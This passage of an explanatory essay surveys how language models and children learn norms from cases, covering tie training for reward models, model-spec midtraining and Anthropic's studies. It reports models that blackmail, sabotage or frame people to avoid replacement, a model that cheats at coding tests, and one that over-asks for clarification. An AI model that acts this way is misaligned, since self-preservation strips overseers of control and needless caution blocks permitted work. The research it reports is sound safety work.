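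McLure and colleagues tested ALIGN on the sketches and maps described earlier. On the sketches, where SAGE alone had scored 55%, they report a 7% improvement. On the maps, ALIGN scored 77% and SAGE 62%, each at its best threshold. Choosing the thresholds after seeing the scores inflates both map scores, but the difference between them was statistically significant.

If the threshold is too low, ALIGN compares examples that differ in many incidental ways and proposes too many conditions. If it is too high, too few examples merge to provide the evidence needed to remove the bad conditions. ALIGN is also limited to the near misses in its examples. If every permitted act in the examples took place by day and every forbidden one at night, ALIGN would keep "by day" as a requirement.

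### Edited pairs and ties

Developers of language models can create the near misses they need by editing responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on raters' choices between responses, adjusting it to favour the preferred ones without a separate reward model. A developer who suspects that the model relies on length can add edited pairs in which the better response is shorter, without changing the training objective.

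This kind of correction can go too far. The newer reward models that scored short wrong answers above long correct ones had apparently been corrected this way. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on ties instead, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in surface features. Developers label one response in each pair as the winner at random, or include the pair twice with opposite labels, and mix the ties into the ordinary data.

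Random labels penalise any strong preference between the two responses. Suppose a model adds m to the longer response's score because of its length. A label favouring the shorter response pushes m down with a strength of 1/(1 + e^−m), and the opposite label pushes it up with a strength of 1 minus that. The stronger the model's preference, the more a label against it changes m and the less a label that agrees with it does. In the table, the shorter response in the edited pair is only negligibly better.

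| Extra score for length (m) | Downward push from the edited pair | Net downward push from a tie with both labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Once the model has no preference about length, the tie stops pushing it. The edited pair keeps pushing, and enough such pairs would train the model to have a bias against long answers. The team's post about the method, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, makes this argument but acknowledges that edited pairs do more per example. A tie with both labels also counts as two examples, so its push per example is at most half the figure shown.

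For a model whose preferences are a weighted sum of features, Moya and colleagues calculate how much ties reduce the weight on a spurious one. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and let r be the variance of the feature's differences in the ties, divided by their mean square in the ordinary pairs. With a single spurious feature, the share of its weight that remains is at most

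α / (α + (1 − α)r)

If r is 5, making 10% of the data ties cuts the weight to at most 64% of its original size, and making 30% ties cuts it to at most 32%. Only a training set made entirely of ties would eliminate the weight, and that set would contain no information about what makes a response good.

The approximation behind the formula holds only when training changes the model slightly, so the experiments matter more for real networks. Moya and colleagues trained small neural networks on data in which spurious features correlated with the better option, then reversed that correlation at test time. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the ordinary data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the data were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%.

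They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating were among the facts that determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant facts, such as the building's age and the size of its lobby, correlated closely with quality during training.

| Training data | Irrelevant facts track quality | Irrelevant facts are random | Irrelevant facts are reversed |
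|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in the irrelevant facts | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The last model did better with reversed facts than with random ones, possibly because it kept a small preference for large lobbies. When lobby size runs exactly opposite to quality, that preference shrinks every gap between hotels but never reverses one, whereas when lobby size is random, a huge lobby can outweigh a slight difference in quality. According to the post, ties made up 30% of the data in this experiment, but α is 0.3 in the paper, which by the paper's own definition would mean 70%.

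### Which ties are worth adding

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore first train a model on ordinary pairs, then pick the ties where its two scores differ most. Picking them takes little compute because the model only has to score each response.

In a revised version of the hotel task, the researchers made each tie by copying seven irrelevant details, such as the street number, from one hotel's profile to another's. Without ties, the same Llama model chose the better hotel 30.5% of the time when those details were reversed. That rose to 74.6% with 500 ties chosen at random from a pool of 2,000, and to 92.1% with 500 chosen by strength of preference.

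A second task is closer to norm learning. Each pair had a safe and an unsafe response to the same request, and the safe one always won. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis, usually more of them in the safe response. Their ties paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. When the diamond pattern was reversed, training with 500 selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ones. Using all 2,000 ties gave only about 75%, and accuracy on data like the training set fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected because the diamonds did help predict the winner in that data.

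Accuracy can also hide continued reliance on a cue. When Moya and colleagues added the ties by continuing to train the finished model, its accuracy with randomly placed diamond emojis rose from 71.1% to 81.7%. But the model also reacted more strongly to the emojis, as the average squared gap between its scores for responses that differed only in diamonds rose from 20.69 to 24.65. Training from scratch with all the ties gave an average squared gap of 0.70.

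### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

The same problem arises when people correct robots. Suppose a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm further from the edge of the table and from a cup beside the laptop, so the correction fits several rules. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest replaying the same movement while the person changes the scene. If the person moves only the laptop, the correction must be about the laptop.

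Each correction is a series of states that runs from bad to acceptable. Ngui and colleagues train a network to give steadily lower costs along the series. They compare FERL, an earlier method that receives only the robot's state and the objects' positions, with two kinds of model that receive more information about the scene. Their relational model receives a hand-built description of where the arm is relative to each object, along with the object's type and attributes, such as whether it is fragile. Moving a laptop left therefore changes this description in the same way as moving the arm right. Their graph models receive the layout of the scene and must learn the relevant relations from it.

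When a cup was next to the laptop, arm corrections did not teach any model that only the laptop mattered. Every model assigned high costs to the area where the two objects had started. After edits that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned a cost close to the intended one. The graph models assigned high costs to too wide an area, and FERL did not link the cost to the laptop.

The relational model did not perform best in every scenario. In one, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers added examples with a closed cup in which the cost should stay the same, much like ties. The graph models came close to zero error with the closed cup and seem better at learning that an attribute matters. They can also represent relations between two objects, such as an open cup near a laptop, whereas the relational model compares each object only with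 the arm.

Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves and repeated each condition with five random seeds. They have not yet studied which corrections people would naturally give. The success of the relational model, like that of the structure-mapping programs, also depends on people having chosen the relations.

### Splitting what a reward model represents

Another fix keeps the same cases but changes how the learner uses them. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal representation of a response into two parts. The first part, with 128 numbers, is meant to hold what makes the response good, and the second, with 512, everything else, such as length and tone. Only the first part determines the score.

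CausalRM trains on ordinary preference pairs with several objectives at once. The scored part must predict raters' choices, and the scored and unscored parts together must preserve most of the original representation. A small extra network learns to predict the choices from the unscored part, and training adjusts that part so that these predictions fail. Further penalties limit how much information each part can carry.

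CausalRM's gains on ordinary tests were modest. It picked the preferred response in 70.1% of mathematics pairs, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model, and in 72.3% of dialogue pairs, compared with 70.6%. On data from other sources, it led by an average of 2.6 points in both areas but did slightly worse than the standard model on two of the nine tests. It also did worse on one of the two mathematics tests that matched its training data. Language models trained with its scores solved more mathematics problems, 74.0% against 67.8%.

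A planted cue made a larger difference. Yang and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred dialogue responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

It is unclear why the method worked so well here, because nothing in the training objective marks the phrase as irrelevant. If the researchers added it independently to each response, then in pairs where only one response had it, that response was preferred 94% of the time. The phrase therefore helps predict choices, which favours keeping it in the scored part. The extra network adds to this pressure by penalising the unscored part for holding anything predictive. The limit on the scored part's information could remove the phrase, but on the main dialogue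 tests with the phrase, dropping that limit lowered performance by only 0.5 points, while dropping the extra network lowered it by 3.3.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) argue that a method can in theory recover the relevant factors even without a measurable stand-in for the spurious ones. Their proof assumes that both kinds of factor produce the text in a particular way. This assumption is hard to check against real preference data because nobody observes the factors directly.

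### Cues that nobody has listed

Edited pairs and environment edits require someone to know, or guess, which features are irrelevant. The teacher, for example, has to suspect that the system is relying on the lobby before varying it. Moya and colleagues say it is an open question how to build useful ties for an unknown feature. The question matters because, under their earlier formula, r is zero when a feature is the same in both responses of every tie, so the ties do not change that feature's weight.

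The post on tie training is more optimistic and suggests asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or other models check the result. Training on these equal-quality pairs could reduce the weight on features that nobody has named, as long as some pairs differ in those features. This is an advantage over pairs edited to vary one feature, but asking for many changes doesn't guarantee enough variety, because the model may leave traces of its own style in every rewrite.

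RRM, an earlier method, gets variety by taking two responses written for other prompts and treating them as a tie for the current prompt. It doesn't need a list of cues. But the two responses usually differ in content as well as style, so the theory behind tie training doesn't cover them.

Someone also has to judge whether two responses are equally good. A commenter on the post imagined a careful judge whose ratings correlate at 0.95 with true quality and a hasty one whose ratings correlate at 0.8. Ties chosen by the careful judge could stop a model from learning the hasty judge's mistakes, but not the mistakes that both judges share. The person who replied accepted this limit.

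Several recent methods search for cues automatically. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's own scores to guide a search for responses that the model misjudges. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for why one response scores higher than another, without a preset list of attributes, and learns from how the scores change when it edits the responses. It then builds new training data to counter the biases it finds. These methods reduce the need to guess at cues, but they still need a way to recognise a mistake.

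*UNMASK* (2026) used a program to search six parts of RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, for surface features that predict the preferred response. The program rediscovered known cues without instructions to look for them. In the part called "Focus", nine of the ten strongest features involved properties such as length and formatting, which a search for telltale words would miss. In the part on precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. That part may have no surface cues, or only cues that the program's vocabulary of features could not express.

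A predictive feature may be a surface feature or part of the norm itself. In the safety part, *UNMASK*'s strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. The apology may be a mannerism, but when a request is dangerous, the refusal may be what the norm requires. If a developer treated the whole phrase as irrelevant and built ties that differ in it, the model would learn to treat refusing and helping as equally good.

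## Teaching the reasons along with the cases

A developer who is unsure whether raters preferred a response for its apology or its refusal could ask them. Reasons help because they determine which other cases a verdict applies to. If smoking in a house is wrong because it harms others indoors, it is also wrong in coffee shops but not in gardens. If it is wrong because the owner hasn't consented, it is also wrong in a garden whose owner objects, but not in a coffee shop whose owner doesn't mind. A learner that has only seen people smoking in other people's crowded living rooms can't tell which norm applies, but the teacher could explain it in one sentence.

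In the formula for disambiguating cases, a reason acts as extra evidence, and it counts even when there are no such cases (k = 0). Suppose a teacher is 50 times as likely to end the fable with "nobody believes a liar" if the norm concerns false alarms as if it concerns shepherds. Hearing this raises the odds that the norm concerns false alarms from 1:1,000 to 1:20. Two disambiguating cases then raise the probability to about 95%, compared with 26.5% without the reason. Repeating the same reason after every story adds little, since the repetitions are not independent. The reason adds nothing if the learner can't connect it to the verdict, and young children often can't.

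### What children take from a story

In *Moral Theme Comprehension in Children*, Narvaez, Gleason and colleagues (1999) tested 50 third-graders aged about eight and a half, 54 fifth-graders aged nearly eleven, and 28 adults. They wrote four stories in which someone faces a moral choice and makes the right one. In one, a girl called Kim receives too much change at a petrol station and has to decide whether to be honest about it. After reading each story, participants had to choose which of four short new stories had the same message. The right answer had different characters and events, while the wrong answers shared the original's actions, its characters or only its setting.

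Third-graders chose correctly 11% of the time, fifth-graders 45% and adults 91%. The third-graders scored below the 25% expected from guessing because they consistently preferred the story with the same actions. Shared actions also misled GPT-4 most when it matched stories by their proverbs.

The third-graders did little better when the researchers put the messages into words. For each of four stories, the children picked two messages from a list of seven or eight, two of which were correct. They averaged 2.7 correct choices out of 8, where guessing would give between 2.0 and 2.3. Differences in reading comprehension explained only part of the gap between the age groups. Narvaez and colleagues could not tell whether the younger children had missed the message, forgotten it, or failed to apply it.

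*Explaining the moral of the story* (Walker and Lombrozo, 2017) describes an earlier study in which five-year-olds watched a television programme about a three-legged dog that others first fear and later accept. The children concluded that they should be kind to three-legged dogs. Walker and Lombrozo wanted to know whether asking children for explanations would help them look past such details.

In the first experiment, an experimenter read a picture book to each of 48 children aged five and six, pausing once in the middle and once at the end. In one book, tall townspeople laugh at a boy called Jocko because he is different, and later make friends with him. At each pause, the experimenter asked half the children to explain an event ("why was Jocko sad?") and the other half only to confirm it ("was Jocko sad?"). Nobody told the children whether their answers were right.

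The children who explained scored 2.7 out of 4 on tests of whether they had grasped the lesson, and the others scored 1.8. Both groups remembered the stories equally well, so the explainers had probably not just paid closer attention. Only 29% of the explainers mentioned anything relevant to the lesson in their explanations. The rest talked about surface details but still seem to have benefited from looking for a reason.

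One of the four tests was a disambiguating case, in which the familiar characters pointed to the wrong answer. The children chose between another story about Jocko and the tall people, with a new lesson, and a story about Jenny, who walks on her hands and whose schoolmates come to accept her. Both groups performed at chance. The experiment gives no evidence that explaining helped in this case, though with 24 children in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit.

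The second experiment involved 96 children and added a group that heard the reason from the experimenter, for example that the tall people played with Jocko because "its okay to be friends with people who are different from you". On a scale of 0 to 5, the children who explained averaged 3.6, those who heard the reason 3.0, and those who only confirmed events 2.9. The last two scores do not differ significantly. This shows that a learner can hear a reason and get almost nothing from it, though a couple of sentences is too little teaching to show that telling children reasons is useless.

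### One taste in cheese, two values

Developers usually teach a language model its norms by fine-tuning it on conversations in which an assistant follows the developer's model specification, or constitution. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, suggest that this can fail because the conversations fit several principles at once. They therefore add a stage, called midtraining, between initial training on general text and fine-tuning. In it, the model trains on generated documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. These documents include internal memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

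To show what the documents contribute, Li and colleagues used conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or because they just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote two specifications, one that attributes the preferences to affordability and one that attributes them to pro-American values. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second. Then they fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

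The first model then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, which the cheese conversations did not cover. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average over four training runs. Someone who inspected only the cheese conversations could not have predicted either outcome, because every conversation fit both values. The documents determined which value each model generalized, much as the learner's prior favors one hypothesis over another in the formula.

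To test whether the documents alone had taught the value, Li and colleagues fine-tuned midtrained models on general instructions without the cheese conversations. Those models showed the value less consistently in new areas, so the examples contributed something, perhaps by getting the model to act on a value it had only read about. According to The Decoder, the documents also had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together.

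### An agent about to be replaced

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent harms people or its employer to protect itself or its goals. In these tests, a model runs a company's email, discovers from the messages that it may be replaced, and could prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were much simpler, each a single exchange with a user, with no tools to operate and nothing for the model to discover.

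For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on similar exchanges that included the assistant's step-by-step reasoning (its chain of thought). This follows the first stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment method. The table shows how often two open models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the below | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
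| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the result in the last row. Models trained on the documents also beat the comparison method when their example conversations contained no reasoning. This may be useful because developers read a model's chain of thought to catch bad intentions, and might prefer not to train the chain of thought to look good.

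The tests differed from the training data much more in form than in subject. The specification discussed self-preservation directly, explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that its ends justify its means. It also used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The results are good evidence that a model can apply a reason learned from documents and simple conversations in an unfamiliar setting, but weaker evidence about norms that the documents never discuss.

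Li and colleagues also varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a given rate of misconduct, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. That comparison leaves out the midtraining documents, which came to 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With enough data, conversations with reasoning caught up with midtraining on Qwen3-32B, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. The test can't distinguish between methods at such low rates, so a harder one might still reveal a difference. It may also be that the documents mainly reduce the number of examples needed, and that a developer with plenty of reasoned examples doesn't need the documents.

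### Near-copies of the test

A second group at Anthropic put the reasons into the examples. Claude 4, the company's 2025 family of models, had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) attribute this largely to gaps in the models' safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its misconduct across three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

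The researchers first used training scenarios that closely resembled the test. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to act unethically. Training on these transcripts only lowered misconduct from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers generated new responses to such scenarios with an extra instruction. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the decision to humans. They then trained the model on the responses without the instruction. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation at greater length. After this training, misconduct fell to about 3%.

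| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies in which the assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that admirable reasoning teaches more than good behaviour alone. The comparison supports this but doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instruction also asked for openness and deference to humans, so it may have changed what the assistant did next as well as how it justified itself. In one example, the assistant finishes its assigned tasks, records the problem openly and looks for the proper channels to raise it. At least one response without the instruction also gave a reason, with the assistant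 rejecting sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity". The 3% also comes from the best of several instructions, and picking the best score after the test makes that instruction look slightly better than it is.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The dataset in the last row of the table, which Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice", is the most interesting for norm learning. The user faces the dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a user who protects a power grid against cyberattacks wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The assistant discusses an earlier incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, suggests ways to speed up approval, and declines to name a new limit because the people responsible for the grid should set it.

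Many of the situations have a common structure, in which someone could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, even though nothing in that conversation looks like an AI agent reading emails about its own replacement. The advice therefore resembles the far analogies that language models found hard to match. Here, training on the advice carried over to the test, and it took about a twenty-eighth as much text as training on the near-copies required. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour.

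The dataset was closer to the test than it looks. To produce it, the researchers gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The scenarios were based on those principles. We could see this as good teaching, since the scenarios had different surface features from the test but still taught the relevant norm, but it means that the researchers already knew which norm the model lacked.

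The advice data also depended heavily on a final rewriting step, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and revised the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the 22% the model started with, so other people's dilemmas were evidently not enough by themselves. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the near-copies, so better answers may explain the advice data's efficiency as much as the change of setting does. The rewriting could have improved the verdicts, the reasons or the tone, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

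The company's released models allow a rougher comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on near-copies of the test and had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at most, but it illustrates how training on a test can leave a developer less able to detect a problem it hasn't solved.

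### Stories about well-behaved machines

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on what it learned from general text when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Much of the writing about AI in that text is science fiction, in which machines often behave badly. In a version of the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, as we would expect if the model were continuing a story about some other machine.

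The researchers therefore generated fictional stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misconduct. Training on a large mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Stories are useful partly because they can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. About 12,000 of the stories described the thoughts of an AI as it showed what the researchers call good "mental health", such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

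Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know why the stories work. The psychological skills may matter, or any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. A fair test would keep the plots and remove the narrated reasons. If the stories worked equally well without the reasons, the model would be learning from them what AIs are like rather than why an action is right.

The researchers ran reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness on versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions that had already trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage over those that had not throughout this training. In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary harmful requests during reinforcement learning. The tools were of no use for the requests, and the changes gave the model no new reasons. Varying these surface features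 still made the model improve somewhat faster on the misconduct scenarios.

### Broad improvement without stated reasons

A June 2026 study from OpenAI suggests that a model may not need stated reasons to generalise well. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations designed to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered twelve areas of life, including health, law and engineering. Each came with criteria for a good response, which determined the model's reward, and the model received this score without an explanation.

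The model trained on the new data did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests that others had built independently of that data. Its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53 tests, and it was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3. In a stricter experiment, the researchers used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score on a test of whether models cheat at impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating.

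Hard cases apparently teach little unless the scoring targets what they are about. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original rewards had produced significant improvements on seven. Similarly, the model in the tool-use experiment kept making pointless searches until it was penalized for them.

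These results don't conflict with the case for teaching reasons, because nobody compared the two methods. The criteria contained much moral thinking, and a model that reasons before it answers may find justifications by itself, like the children who explained without being told the moral. It might also have learned something cruder, such as caution, since its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But caution can't be the whole explanation, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the questions both models had answered.

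The new model's trained behaviour was also harder to undo. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The new model also kept more of its good conduct after the researchers fine-tuned it to give harmful medical advice. But the comparison model in that fine-tuning test had received no reinforcement learning, so any long training might have had the same effect.

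### Attempts outside Anthropic

Most of this evidence comes from developers testing their own methods with their own tests. The Decoder reports that Li and colleagues studied only one form of misalignment and did not check whether the benefit persists after reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on details of Anthropic's training, and that zero misconduct in their scenarios doesn't guarantee safety in others.

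The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash, and its informal report is the closest thing to an outside replication. The team wrote a document describing positive traits, generated articles and conversations from it, and used four tests that differed considerably from the training conversations. In one, the model plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to get it to endorse a delusion. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved the results on all four tests. Midtraining on the articles improved the results on most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. The team got midtraining to work only after many weeks of failed attempts, which frequently damaged the model's other abilities.

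The model also learned new surface rules from the team's data. To teach it when to take initiative, the team generated conversations in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. Each conversation was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". According to the team, a model that sees too many examples of "if X, then Y" can reduce its errors by learning "always do Y". Giving a reason for asking would not necessarily have prevented this, since none of the examples showed when the reason doesn't apply. The team now uses a language model to search generated data for such patterns before training.

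Two other studies had less success with documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The first was trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs that choose the right action, including why they rejected the alternative. The second was trained on documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and the third on neither. After reasoning training in mathematics and coding, the three did about equally well on average in tests of agents. In chat tests, the two copies trained on documents scored as well as or better than the third, which suggests that the documents' subject, alignment, mattered more than which choice the AIs in them made.

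OpenAI's experiment differed from Li and colleagues' method in two ways, so it is not a failed replication. The documents described AIs in general rather than the model's own specification, and the model was not later trained on examples of good conduct. In Li and colleagues' experiments, midtraining also had much less effect without that later training. OpenAI did find one exception that fits Anthropic's results. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs did better on a blackmail scenario than the one that had read about badly behaved AIs.

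*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from training on documents about values disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the later training rewarded harmlessness, which reinforced the documents. A reason that a model has only read about may need that kind of reinforcement to keep influencing its behavior.

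### Reciting a reason and following it

A model could also learn to produce reasons the way it learns to produce any other text, without letting them guide what it does. One of the transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues publish shows a model stating a relevant objection and then setting it aside. Before the new training, the model had found out about an engineer's affair. It wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and then concluded that its mission mattered more.

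Kutasov and colleagues looked for signs that their models were merely reciting the constitution. The experimental models that recalled it more accurately also answered open questions in line with it and blackmailed less. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had absorbed the content to some extent. This evidence is fairly weak, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve recall and conduct separately. A model that had adopted the constitution's values should answer "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" alike, but the researchers also found a gap between the two answers, which persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

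Google DeepMind's experience supports the same conclusion. Its first midtrained models could list the desired traits better than before but did not reliably show them in conversation. Their behavior improved only after the team had improved its data.

The misconduct scenarios can't show whether a model has learned the reasons or merely become passive, because the right answer in all of them is to leave the harmful option alone. In another published transcript, a model trained on the advice data decides to accept its own replacement partly because the company's chief executive has approved it and the security team knows about it. Changing those facts would create a contrast pair for reasons. If an employee were secretly replacing the system without authority, blackmail would still be wrong, but a model that follows its stated reason should alert management, while one that has only learned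 to accept replacement passively would say nothing.

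## Whether shared structure can replace explicit rules

Li and colleagues' models got both reasons and rules from the same documents, so they never had to rely on cases alone. Philosophers and legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a learner could. In this dispute, an explicit rule is a general statement, short enough to read, that links certain facts to a verdict.

Some philosophers and builders of analogy programs think that the pattern shared by well-chosen cases can replace an explicit rule. Critics reply that finding that pattern first requires a rule to decide which similarities matter. Many people who model legal reasoning take a middle view, in which past cases limit what a rule can mean and rules limit which cases count as alike.

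### Judging without stated principles

A pattern that SAGE has merged from several rescues works much like a rule, although nobody wrote it. Blass and Forbus thought that people might judge in a similar way, since many follow double effect without being able to state it. They also cite Jonathan Haidt's finding that people often judge first and look for a justification afterwards, in which case the justification can't have produced the judgment.

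Perhaps nobody has to tell a learner the rule, but the learner's verdicts may still follow one. English speakers put adjectives in a regular order ("a big red bus"), and few of them can state the order, but linguists can write it down. Philosophers have done the same for the principle of double effect.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. He argues that a fact may count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if you learn that he stole it from a library.

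The example of the borrowed book doesn't rule out principles, because "return what you borrowed unless the lender stole it" gives the right verdict whether the lender owned the book or stole it. Dancy's argument against principles works only if the exceptions are endless, or at least too many to write down. But if the right verdicts had no pattern, no learner could use a finite set of cases to judge a new one, as Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000. Anyone who wants to teach by cases therefore needs a milder particularism, in which a pattern exists but is too complicated to state.

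Dancy suggested that neural networks might help explain how people classify situations without principles. Marcello Guarini questioned this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), partly by examining small recurrent networks that classify moral cases. He relies on the notion of a surveyable standard, one of limited length and complexity. Such a standard may be contributory, meaning it identifies something that counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. An example would be "it counts against a rescue if someone's death is the means to it".

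Guarini also doubts that Dancy can explain why similarity comes in degrees. On the double-effect account, the thrown guest case is morally closer to the footbridge case than to the patio case. We can explain this by listing the features each pair shares, and such a list is a set of contributory standards. If no feature affects the verdict consistently, it is hard to see what makes one precedent closer than another.

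Suppose a toy network has learned a weight of +4 for preventing several deaths, −3 for killing someone and a further −2 if the death is the means of rescue, and it approves of any act with a total above zero. It approves of throwing the bomb onto the patio (4 − 3 = 1) and rejects throwing the guest (4 − 3 − 2 = −1). Nobody wrote a principle, but anyone can read three contributory standards from the weights. A feature whose effect depends on another feature, like Dancy's borrowed book, needs an extra weight for the combination. With enough combinations, nobody can read the standards from the weights any more. SAGE's patterns are still readable, but the weights of a large language model are not, even if some short standard roughly fits its verdicts.

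### Which similarities count

Nelson Goodman's "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) makes the classic objection to relying on similarity. Any two things have countless properties in common, so calling them similar tells us little until someone specifies which properties matter. If those are the properties that affect the verdict, specifying them seems very much like stating a rule.

A small calculation supports him. Take two features, whether a case involves a bomb and whether the death is a means. They allow four kinds of case:

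- **Patio:** a bomb, and the death is a side effect.
- **Thrown guest:** a bomb, and the death is a means.
- **Trolley switch:** no bomb, and the death is a side effect.
- **Footbridge:** no bomb, and the death is a means.

If every way of grouping these four kinds of case counts as a property, there are 2^4 = 16 properties, because each kind is either in a group or out of it. The patio and the thrown guest share 2^2 = 4 properties, because each of the other two kinds may be in or out of a group that contains them both. The patio and the trolley switch also share four, as does every other pair. Satosi Watanabe proved the general result in 1969 and named it after the ugly duckling, which on this count resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Dismissing some of these properties as peculiar, such as "involves a bomb or kills as a side effect", requires first ranking some properties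 above others.

Legal scholars have argued about this for decades, because common-law judges claim to reason by analogy. A favourite example is the 1896 New York case *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company*, in which a thief took a passenger's money from his cabin at night. Innkeepers had to pay for such thefts even when they had not been careless, but railways did not have to do the same for thefts from sleeping cars. The court treated the steamboat as a floating inn, because a passenger who takes a private room has much the same relationship with the company as a guest has with an innkeeper. It did so even though a steamboat looks more like a train, since both carry ticket-holders along a route.

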